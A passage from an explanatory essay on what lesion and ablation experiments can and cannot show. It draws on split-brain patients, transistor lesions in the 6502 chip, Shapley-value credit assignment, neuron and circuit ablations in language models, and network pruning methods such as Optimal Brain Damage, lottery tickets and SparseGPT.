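The surgeons had no reason to cut the patient's optic chiasm, so Michael Gazzaniga, then Sperry's graduate student, needed another way to keep information out of one hemisphere. Anything to the left of where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, whichever eye it enters, and anything to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Gazzaniga therefore had the patient look at a fixed point on a screen and showed a picture on one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for an eye movement to bring it into the other half of the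 visual field.

In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. The patients could name the picture when it appeared on the right but not when it appeared on the left, whereas people with an intact callosum easily name pictures on either side. When the picture appeared on the left, the patients could still point to the matching object or pick it up with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls. The right hemisphere had therefore processed the picture well enough to identify it, but this information no longer reached the hemisphere that controls speech.

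*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but, when asked for a drawing, draws a fire with the left hand, and neither hemisphere combines the two words into "hot dog".

### Why ordinary behaviour hid the loss

Split-brain patients are hard to spot even when you know all this. In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) said that after six months to a year of recovery, a patient with no other major brain damage would usually go unnoticed in a first conversation or even a routine medical examination.

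When a doctor holds up a pen and asks what it is, both hemispheres see it, because the patient can look around freely. The left hemisphere then answers from what it saw. It can also do most of what an examination requires, and Sperry thought its skill with language largely explained why earlier researchers had found no symptoms. Some information also crosses between the hemispheres without the callosum. Emotional reactions spread through the brain stem, which the operation leaves intact, and Sperry found that they could help the left hemisphere guess at a picture only the right had seen. Patients also get better with time at sharing information by other routes, according to *The corpus callosum and creativity revisted*.

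Asking the patients would not have helped much either, because a patient can explain away the effects of a lesion without noticing a deficit to report. One of them, P.S., could read with his right hemisphere but speak only with his left. When the experimenters showed the command "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood, and when they asked why, he said he needed to stretch. His left hemisphere had no access to the command but produced a plausible reason, and he showed no sign of confusion.

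The problem with Akelaitis's evidence was the kind of tests he used, not the number. A hundred more tests that gave both hemispheres the same information, or that the left hemisphere could pass unaided, would probably have made the null result look stronger without making it more informative. Partial cuts may also have contributed to the null result, since seven of his first ten patients still had part of the callosum.

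The split-brain experiments also corrected a wrong conclusion drawn from a real loss of function. Damage to certain areas of the left hemisphere can leave a person unable to read, and neurologists had concluded that the undamaged right hemisphere could not read at all. But the right hemispheres of split-brain patients could read single words, which the patients showed by choosing the matching object. Sperry suggested that a damaged left hemisphere suppresses the right one as long as the callosum connects them. Critics replied that years of epilepsy might have shifted language to these patients' right hemispheres, and he conceded that the question was not fully settled. If Sperry was right, some of the reading loss comes from signals that the damaged hemisphere still sends, which resembles spoofing in an ablation.

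Some researchers doubt that the separation is as deep as the classic experiments suggest. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues described patients with a completely cut callosum who could respond with either hand to things on either side. Volz and Gazzaniga proposed that one hemisphere might be picking up cues from movements the other had started. Both also co-wrote the 2025 study, which again found the classic failures in three new patients but found none of them in a fourth.

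### The patient with one centimetre left

The fourth patient, BT, had the operation at 22. For technical reasons, his surgeon spared about a centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part of the callosum. According to standard maps, different parts of the callosum carry different kinds of information, with vision crossing in the splenium and touch a little further forward. Bekir and colleagues therefore predicted that BT would pass the visual tasks and fail all the others.

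They compared him with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose surgeons had cut the callosum completely. Each task had a version that one hemisphere could do alone and a crossed version that needed both. In the visual task, the examiner held up one to five fingers at the edge of the patient's vision, and the patient said how many. In one touch task, the examiner touched a finger of one hand, out of the patient's sight, and the patient indicated the same finger on the other hand. Bekir and colleagues diagnosed a disconnection when a patient scored above chance on the one-hemisphere version but not on the crossed one. The table gives scores on the crossed versions.

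| Crossed task | Chance | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count fingers on the left | 20% | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not completed |
| Same number of fingers on both sides? | 50% | 9/10 | 4/10 | not tested | 2/4 |
| Find the matching finger on the other hand | 20% (BT, LJ) or 25% (NR, TJ) | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 20% | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
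| Copy block patterns with the right hand | undefined | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/2 | not tested |
| Make gestures with the left hand on spoken command | undefined | 6/6 | 5/6 | 4/12 | 0/3 |
| Months since surgery | | 70, then about 87 | 6 | 34 | 26 |

BT passed every test. The contrast with TJ was clearest on the matching-finger task. When TJ had to answer with the same hand that the examiner had touched, she got 26 out of 26, so she could feel the touches. When she had to answer with the other hand, she got 4 out of 30, fewer than the seven or eight expected from guessing. Yet when the examiner put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing there. The examiner stopped after one trial to spare her the frustration.

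The other contrasts are less clear. NR, whose callosum was completely cut, copied all the block patterns and made nearly all the gestures. His family said he regularly practised similar exercises in rehabilitation, and both of his hemispheres may be able to do these tasks. The naming test is also weak evidence of a difference between the patients, because NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, which counts as chance (p = 0.058), and BT named four, which counts as a pass (p = 0.007).

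BT's perfect scores also come from very few trials. Someone who succeeds 70% of the time would get four out of four about 24% of the time, so the finger-counting result can't rule out a moderate loss. Ten out of ten on the touch task is better evidence against one, since someone with that success rate would manage it only about 3% of the time.

Brain imaging supports the behavioural result. Santander, Bekir and colleagues studied the same group of patients in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measuring how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. This coordination broke down across the brain in patients who had lost the whole callosum, but remained widespread in those who kept part of it, even if only a centimetre of splenium.

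The finding perhaps surprised researchers more than it should have, since Sperry wrote in 1977 that animals could combine information from both sides if surgeons left either the anterior commissure, one of the smaller bundles, or a one-centimetre strand at the back of the callosum. He estimated that such a minimal connection had several hundred thousand fibres. But a centimetre is a larger share of a monkey's callosum than of a person's, and the anterior commissure does not seem to do the same job in people. It was intact in all four of the 2025 patients, and three of them still failed.

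Earlier patients who kept only the splenium had mixed results. A 1971 report described broad transfer between the hemispheres, but without MRI scans nobody could confirm which fibres remained. A 1989 study found selective failures in a patient tested within six months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain probably reorganised over nearly six years, and the surviving fibres came to carry other kinds of information. They cannot confirm this because nobody gave him these tests soon after the operation, so he may never have had the deficits.

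BT also had far longer to recover than the other three, but time alone probably doesn't explain his scores, since Sperry and his colleagues kept finding disconnection in patients with complete cuts over many years of testing. The size of the remnant may matter too. Another patient, JKN, failed some tasks and may have kept less of the splenium than BT. With only one patient like BT, nobody can separate the effects of time, remnant size and how his brain was organised before surgery.

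### Tests that need the part, and remnants that hide its loss

A lesion or ablation can reveal a part's function only if the test requires that part. A test of the callosum must give the information to one hemisphere, require the response from the other, and leave no other route between them. If an attention head copies names from earlier in a text, removing it may change nothing on texts without names. Some heads that looked dispensable on one benchmark have turned out to matter on another. Sperry's group had to work out what the callosum might carry before they could design a test that required it, and running more general-purpose tests is a poor substitute for that kind of hypothesis.

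Gazzaniga's method also shows that carefully chosen inputs can replace a second lesion. Sperry and Myers cut the chiasm in cats to remove the alternative route, while Gazzaniga left it intact in people and showed them pictures in positions where that route could not deliver them to both hemispheres. Researchers who suspect that two parts of a network compensate for each other's loss can likewise remove both, or look for inputs that only one of them can handle.

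BT's case adds a problem that better-targeted tests do not solve by themselves. Bekir and colleagues used tasks that do need the callosum, as the failures of the other patients confirm, and still found no effect of removing most of it. Suppose that a network's output is

y = max(c1, c2, …, c100)

where every c carries the same positive number x. Anyone can set 99 of the hundred channels to zero and the output will still be x. Removing the last one takes it to zero. A researcher who stopped at 99 would know that one channel is enough, but would be wrong to conclude that the other 99 had carried nothing, or that the connection as a whole was useless.

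The fibres of the callosum are probably not exact copies like these. A remnant might also be enough because the tasks demand so little. To report which of five fingers the examiner touched, one hemisphere has to send the other only about 2.3 bits of information, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Fibres that can carry 2.3 bits within a few seconds may not carry everything a pianist needs to coordinate both hands. The scores count only right and wrong answers, so they would miss a slower or less detailed transfer. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may have been insensitive to whatever the front of the callosum does. BT's result is also a null result, and treating it as proof that the missing fibres did nothing would repeat the mistake of the 1940s.

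Of the possible explanations for BT's scores, only reorganisation cannot apply to a network with frozen weights. If such a network still passes a test after a researcher removes most of a part, either the remaining weights could already do the job or the test didn't require what was removed. The researcher can check by removing the rest of that part and running the same inputs again.

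## Removing every part in turn from a chip and from small groups of neurons

Researchers can judge how much lesions reveal by performing them on a machine whose engineers already know what its parts do.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) damaged each of the 3,510 switching transistors in turn in a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had built the simulation by photographing the chip under a microscope and tracing its wiring, and it is accurate enough to run old Atari games. Jonas and Kording held one transistor at a time permanently on, started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and checked whether each game drew its first frame.

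| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

A researcher who knew nothing about chips might call a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading". Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary numbers, and whether a game needs that circuit depends on which instructions its program runs. The result holds for these three games, but it reveals little about what the transistor does and would probably not apply to other games.

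Their criticism concerns the transistors that mattered, but the 1,565 that didn't seem to matter are just as easy to misread. Silicon costs money, so the designers are unlikely to have included that many transistors, 45% of the total, for no reason. The test ended at the first frame, and the simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so a transistor that the processor needs only later in a game would seem not to matter. Holding a transistor on also changes nothing if it is already on whenever the game needs it, although holding it off might crash the processor. And since Jonas and Kording damaged only one transistor at a time, they could not have detected a pair in which each makes up for the loss of the other, like h1 and h2 in the four-neuron network.

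Their counts also show that the list of apparently useless transistors depends on how many games are tested. A transistor whose removal stops only Pitfall looks useless if Pitfall isn't tested. On average, 1,756 transistors would have seemed useless if only one game had been tested, and 1,627 if two had been. Testing a fourth game could shorten the list further but not lengthen it.

Jonas and Kording suggest controlling which code the processor runs. If the processor did the same arithmetic operation at every step, a lesion that caused a failure would point to the circuits for that operation. Sperry's group did something similar when they designed tasks that required the corpus callosum.

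### A neuron that seems idle and a connection that does not

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied the problem in a neural network small enough to lesion in many combinations. They trained networks to play Space Invaders with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and breeds the next generation from the best players. The network they chose has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and each of six output neurons stands for an action.

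The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and about 1,652 for human players. It played badly, but it did use what was on the screen, since its score dropped to 175 when the experimenters fed it noise instead. They then lesioned every neuron and every connection, one at a time, by setting the relevant connections to zero, and tested each lesion in 512 trials of 16 games.

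Removing a single neuron usually made little difference to the score. This was true of neuron 0, which has 11 connections, including one to itself. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only this self-connection, the score fell more than after any other single lesion.

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it strongly, and its self-connection inhibits it, which normally keeps its output low enough for another action to win. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the input adds 3 to neuron 0 and the self-connection subtracts half of the neuron's own output. The output then settles at 2, because 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the highest output decides the action and the best alternative, such as firing the laser, has an output of 2.5, that alternative wins.

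| Connections removed | Output of neuron 0 | Best alternative | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 2.5 | the agent plays |
| self-connection | 3 | 2.5 | the agent freezes |
| input from −4 | 0 | 2.5 | the agent plays |
| both | 0 | 2.5 | the agent plays |

Removing the whole neuron cuts both connections, so the agent keeps playing. Cutting only the self-connection leaves the excitation unopposed, and the agent stands still until the aliens shoot it. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that this arrangement is wasteful, because evolution could have removed the harmful input instead of cancelling it with a second connection.

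A drop in performance after an ablation is therefore good evidence that the part has an effect in the network as it stands, but its only effect may be to cancel out another part. Here a designer could delete both connections without lowering the score.

### The Sprague effect

Brains can also work better after a second lesion than after the first. In 1966 James Sprague described cats that had lost a large area at the back of the cortex on one side and no longer responded to things in the opposite half of their visual field. As *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* recounts, their vision partly returned when he also removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, or cut the fibres joining the two colliculi. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes towards things. This recovery is called the Sprague effect.

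Sprague thought that each colliculus inhibits the other, so that removing one frees its partner. Later experiments with a more selective lesion contradicted this. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, injecting ibotenic acid, which destroys the neurons in the colliculus but spares the fibres passing through it, does not restore the lost responses. The recovery seems to come from cutting some of these fibres, which start in the substantia nigra and inhibit the colliculus on the opposite side. Surgical removal destroyed both neurons and fibres, so the effect of cutting the fibres was mistaken for an effect of removing the colliculus itself. In brains as in artificial networks, the conclusion can depend on the kind of lesion used.

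*A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* cites similar recoveries in stroke patients and reports a related result in rodents. Inactivating a frontal area on one side biased the animals' responses towards one half of the visual field, and inactivating it on both sides removed the bias. Inhibition between the two sides could explain this, but so could compensation by other areas when both sides were inactivated.

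Experimenters who damage only the superior colliculus could also wrongly conclude that detecting spots of light doesn't depend on it. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which animals with damage to the colliculus alone could still detect the spots. Animals with damage to the primary visual cortex alone missed them at first but detected them again after a month or two. When experimenters removed both structures, the animals were completely blind in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected.

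### Sharing out the credit

Since the effect of removing a part depends on what else is missing, Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged over many combinations. They used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of people earn together. Start with a network in which every part is switched off, and switch the parts back on one at a time in some order. Each part gets credit for the change in the score when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

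φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_R [ v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R)) ]

Here n is the number of parts, R runs through all n! orders of the parts, Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before part i in R, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are working.

The four neurons can be added to the network in 24 orders, and the score is the network's output at x = 3. Whichever of h1 and h2 is added first raises the output from 0 to 3, and the other then adds nothing. h1 comes before h2 in 12 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is (12 × 3 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 1.5, and h2 also gets 1.5. h3 and h4 never change the output, so they get 0. Removing one neuron at a time gives all four a value of zero, so only the Shapley values distinguish the redundant pair, h1 and h2, from h3 and h4.

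At x = 3, the Shapley value can't distinguish h3 from h4, which really is useless, because it misses what h3 does on larger numbers. At x = 150, the values are 75 for h1, 75 for h2, 50 for h3 and 0 for h4. Averaging over combinations of parts doesn't show what a part does on inputs that nobody tested.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four properties that no other way of sharing credit combines:

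- The values of all the parts add up to the score of the whole network (or, if an empty network scores something, to the difference).
- Parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal values.
- A part that never changes the score in any combination gets 0.
- If somebody adds two scores together, each part's values for them add up too.

However, a value of 0 doesn't prove that a part never changes the score. Suppose the output is |h1 − h2| and both neurons produce 3. The intact network outputs 0, and removing either neuron changes this to 3. The neuron that joins first gets +3 and the other gets −3, so each averages 0 over the two orders. To show that a part has no effect even after other damage, a researcher has to check the separate differences rather than their average.

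The same arithmetic explains the signs that Fakhar and Hilgetag found in their network. Suppose the agent in the made-up example scores 1 point if it plays and 0 if it freezes. If the input from −4 is added before the self-connection, the input lowers the score by 1 and the self-connection then restores it. If the self-connection is added first, neither changes the score. Averaged over the two orders, the self-connection gets +0.5 and the input −0.5. In the real network, too, the self-connection had a high positive value and the input a large negative one, although cutting the input alone had no effect.

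The analysis ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. This is compatible with the null result from removing it alone, because that lesion is only one of the many comparisons in the average. If the neuron adds almost nothing when all the others are working, its high value must come from networks in which other neurons are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace its importance to the self-connection. But removing the neuron also removes the harmful input, so the mechanism in the table doesn't fully explain why damaged networks do better with the neuron than without it.

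### The cost of trying combinations

The 51 connections have more than two million billion subsets. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders instead of trying all of them, and tested about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but it can easily miss a rare combination in which some part is essential.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight blocks of neurons called experts, and the model uses two of the eight for each token. They treated each of the 256 experts as one part and again sampled 1,000 orders. This took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor, even after they reduced the precision of the weights to speed it up. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, 56 times the number of experts in Mixtral, so treating each neuron as a part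 would take about 500 days at the same speed per test.

In the first layer, removing one particular expert lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven together made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues also ranked all 256 experts by how much they contribute to arithmetic, then removed them in order of rank while the model solved school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 14% without the 70 lowest-ranked experts and to zero without the 40 highest-ranked. Removing only the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly, so that expert had a harmful effect rather than none.

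They found a much cleaner null result in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 200 neurons in its hidden layer. When they trained with a penalty on large weights, they could remove the 160 lowest-ranked neurons together without affecting accuracy. Removing the other 40 reduced accuracy to chance, so the 160 could not recognise the digits by themselves. Together, these results rule out the simplest kind of redundancy, in which either group could replace the other. This is much stronger evidence that the 160 do little on such digits than 160 separate null results would be. It doesn't cover other inputs, and some of the 160 might still matter if only a few of the 40 were missing.

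### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can test every subset of a small enough group of neurons instead of sampling. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of twelve neurons in small language models. The study started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. This shows that the group matters, but not how many of the 18 must be removed to change the answer.

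Yavuz first gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right option minus its raw score for the wrong one. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of the twelve selected neurons were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing them on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

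But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by at most about 1%. Replacing them with their average over other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons' activity hardly varied between questions. It typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed from its average on the other questions by only about 0.12.

The twelve neurons closely resemble the imagined attention head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing them removes a nearly constant output that the other two ablations keep. The model's answers depend on this output, but the neurons show no sign of carrying information about Paris or any other city.

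Whether these neurons "do nothing" therefore depends on whether their average output is deleted too. An engineer could remove all twelve and add their average output as a fixed number, with almost no effect on these questions. Deleting the neurons without adding that constant would weaken the answers, but a test that counted only right and wrong answers might miss the loss. In a pilot run, zeroing any of the 4,096 subsets removed less than half of the margin, so the right option stayed ahead and such a test would have found no effect. All the questions were about capitals and in the same format, so the neurons' activity might vary more on other text and carry information there.

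In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the values of twelve neurons from a run on the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into a run on the full question. The model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Similar switches happened on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. They never happened when random neurons were used instead.

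Changing the preference rarely took all twelve neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. On other questions a single neuron was sometimes enough. On 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the preference, Yavuz also found two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed it. This happened mostly when the model's original margin was small, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small margin after seeing some of the data.

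This is different from the redundancy of h1 and h2, where a researcher has to remove both to see any effect. Here, changing either subset was enough. The experiment was also unlikely to find neurons like h1 and h2. Half of each group consisted of the neurons with the strongest individual effects, and the rest were chosen using an estimate of individual effects. Two neurons that fully compensate for each other's removal would score near zero on both measures and be left out of the group, so testing every subset of the group would not reveal them.

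### When the type of ablation matters

The types of ablation agreed much better in Yavuz's second experiment. For a group of neurons that Yavuz had selected by zeroing, replacing their values with those from another question did about as much damage as setting them to zero. This suggests that the first result was not typical, and larger comparisons support that.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits, the sets of parts responsible for a task, in five models with up to four billion weights. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top 10% of parts by estimated importance. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) and once with individual neurons,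 estimating importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They then ablated each circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples.

They calculated two numbers, which the table gives as averages over all the models and tasks. Necessity is how much more accuracy a model lost when they ablated the circuit than when they ablated a random set of parts of the same size and type, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated other tasks' circuits.

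| Circuits | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The type of ablation changed the numbers but not the overall pattern, though it affected some individual results more than others. For the neurons that RelP selected in one version of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, necessity dropped from 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.36 with mean ablation. The choice of importance estimate mattered much more than the type of ablation, at least for whole components.

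The agreement may be partly due to how Li and Subramani selected the parts. Both their estimates multiply a gradient by the change in a part's activity between two contrasting inputs, such as two different sums. A part with constant output gets a score near zero, so neurons like those in Yavuz's first experiment would never enter the circuit. Yavuz had selected neurons by how much damage zeroing them caused, which favours parts with a large constant output.

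*Beyond Importance* (2026) found similar agreement in GPT-2-small. It divided the model into 24 groups of parts and ranked them by their importance for recalling facts. The neurons in the first layer ranked highest whether the experimenters zeroed their values, replaced them with averages or swapped in values from another input, although the size of the effect varied. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation did not distinguish between two sets of attention heads, since ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The experimenters therefore used zero ablation for their main test. Zero ablation is reasonable for testing what happens when the heads are completely off, but choosing a method because it separates two groups makes it easier to find the difference one expected.

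*Through the Looking Glass* offers an explanation for why zeros preserved far more predictions than resampled values when the experimenters kept only a small circuit. Most of what a model's parts add at a given position lowers the score of the token the model ends up predicting. Replacing the parts outside the circuit with zeros removes this effect along with everything else they add, so the predicted token can score even higher than in the intact model. A researcher could then conclude that the deleted parts were unnecessary, even though some of them had been lowering the score.

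The specificity gaps in the table are also relevant to the "Donkey Kong transistor". When EAP-IG was used to find circuits of whole components, ablating another task's circuit damaged performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. The circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, and many of their parts seem to be general-purpose, like the 1,560 transistors that all three games needed. Circuits of individual neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of the same neurons appear in the circuits for different examples of that task.

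This variation between examples can also produce a null result. Li and Subramani used a separately trained network to break Gemma-2-2B's activity down into patterns called features. They tested the model on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they ablated the 256 features that were important in at least half of the examples, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated the most important tenth of the features for each sentence separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. The second ablation removed more features, probably over a thousand per sentence, which may account for some of the difference. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between sentences.

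## Networks that keep their scores after losing most of their weights

Engineers who prune networks delete millions or billions of weights at once, far more than anyone could remove by testing subsets of neurons, and check whether the network still works. If it does, the deleted weights can't have been covering only for one another, since all of them are gone. But most pruning methods also change the remaining weights, so the score no longer shows what the deleted weights did in the original network.

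### Estimating what a weight contributes

To find the dispensable weights, one could delete each weight in turn and measure the loss, but this takes far too long in a large network. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the result instead. If every weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, the loss E changes by approximately

δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ·δwᵢ + ½·Σᵢ hᵢᵢ·δwᵢ² + ½·Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ·δwᵢ·δwⱼ

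Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and the curvature hᵢᵢ measures how quickly that gradient changes as the weight changes. Each hᵢⱼ measures how much changing weight i alters the effect of changing another weight, j.

Three assumptions make this manageable. Training has finished, so the loss is at the bottom of a valley and all the gradients are zero. The weights don't interact, so the hᵢⱼ terms drop out. And the changes are small enough to ignore terms with higher powers. Deleting a weight moves it from w to 0, so δw = −w, and the estimated rise in loss, called the saliency, is

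saliency = ½·h·w²

By this formula, a small weight can matter more than a large one. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.02 has a saliency of ½ × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Deleting the smaller weight should raise the loss four times as much as deleting the larger one.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and has 2,578 adjustable weights. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual rise in error well until they deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that the error rose faster than predicted, because the deleted weights were larger and their interactions mattered more. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in error.

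The saliency is an average over the training examples, so it doesn't measure what a weight does on other inputs. In the four-neuron network, the saliency of h3's weights is exactly zero if the curvature is measured on numbers from 0 to 10.

The choice of score matters here too. In an earlier digit network with 10,000 weights, Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer, which eliminated half of the weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to have done nothing useful.

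### When weights share a job

Suppose again that two neurons always produce the same output and feed into one sum through weights a and b. Both output 1, the right answer is 1, and the loss is (a + b − 1)². Weight decay favours an equal split, so a = b = 0.5.

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| delete a | 0.25 |
| delete a and b | 1 |
| delete a and raise b to 1 | 0 |

The curvature for each weight is 2, so each has a saliency of ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, which is correct for a single deletion. The two saliencies add up to 0.5, but deleting both weights raises the error by 1. The other 0.5 comes from the interaction between the weights, which Optimal Brain Damage leaves out.

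The last row is the idea behind a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interaction terms and asked how much the loss would rise if all the other weights shifted to compensate as well as they could. The answer is

L = w² / (2·[H⁻¹])

where H is the full table of curvatures and interactions, and [H⁻¹] is the entry for the deleted weight in the inverse of that table. The method deletes the weight with the smallest L and shifts the others accordingly. Interactions were strong in every problem that Hassibi and Stork examined.

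They also found a case in which the simpler methods did lasting damage. They trained a network with nine weights to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting either the smallest weight or the one selected by Optimal Brain Damage left a network that could not learn XOR even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest, and brought the error back to zero. So retraining can't always make up for the loss of a small weight.

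### Three claims that pruning results seem to support

People often take a successful pruning result as evidence for any of these claims:

- The deleted weights did nothing.
- The remaining weights can learn to do the whole job.
- A smaller network could have done the job from the start.

In the example with a and b, weight a supplied half of the output, so it certainly did something. But b can take over, and a network that never had weight a could have learned the same task. Pruning tests whether the deleted weights did anything only if the remaining weights are left unchanged.

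Retraining made a large difference in the experiments that popularized pruning. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Pool and colleagues used magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, to cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million. After 173 hours of retraining, more than twice the 75 hours of the original training, the pruned network had an error rate of 42.77%, compared with 42.78% before pruning. Without retraining, they could delete only about half of the weights before accuracy fell.

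Deleting eight-ninths of AlexNet's weights reduced its accuracy until retraining restored it. The ninefold reduction is therefore strong evidence that the remaining weights can learn to match the original accuracy, but not that the deleted weights did nothing.

Whether a connection can be removed without lowering the network's score may depend on the test images. In one of the digit networks, Han and colleagues found that pruning had mostly removed connections from the edges of the image, because the digits were in the middle. Those connections might matter for a digit in a corner.

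### Lottery tickets and the use of surplus weights

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether a smaller network could have learned the task from the start. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset each remaining weight to its initial random value, and trained only those weights. They usually repeated this over many rounds and, in the digit network, deleted a fifth of the remaining weights each time.

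A digit-recognition network with 21% of its weights learned faster than the full network, and one with 3.6% did about as well as the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. In several small image classifiers, they found winning tickets with at most 10 to 20% of the weights.

The winning tickets needed their original starting values. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21% of the weights were left. With the original values, it didn't fall below that level until only 2.9% were left. So a smaller network could have matched the full network's accuracy, but they had to train the full network to find it.

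Frankle and Carbin conjectured that training picks out a well-initialised subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more such subsets. On this view, the surplus weights make it easier for training to find a good subset but are useless afterwards. This is a more specific version of Gwern's suggestion that extra size makes learning easier.

They did not test the conjecture, and the existence of winning tickets doesn't establish it. A winning ticket is trained without the network's other weights, so its own weights end up different from those in the full network. The other weights might still do something in the full network, and they could have helped during training in ways other than offering more starting points.

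### Deleting half of a language model

Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so in 2023 researchers developed pruning methods that don't require it. These methods come closer to testing whether the deleted weights did anything.

In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) adapted Optimal Brain Surgeon to work on one layer at a time. The method runs sample text through the model, deletes weights, and adjusts others in the layer so that its output on that text changes as little as possible. They deleted half of the weights in the main layers of OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion weights, and its perplexity fell from 8.35 to 8.21. When they deleted the smallest half of the weights in each layer without adjusting any others, perplexity rose to about 43,000. The method worked less well on smaller models, and the perplexity of the 125-million-weight version rose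 from 27.66 to 36.85.

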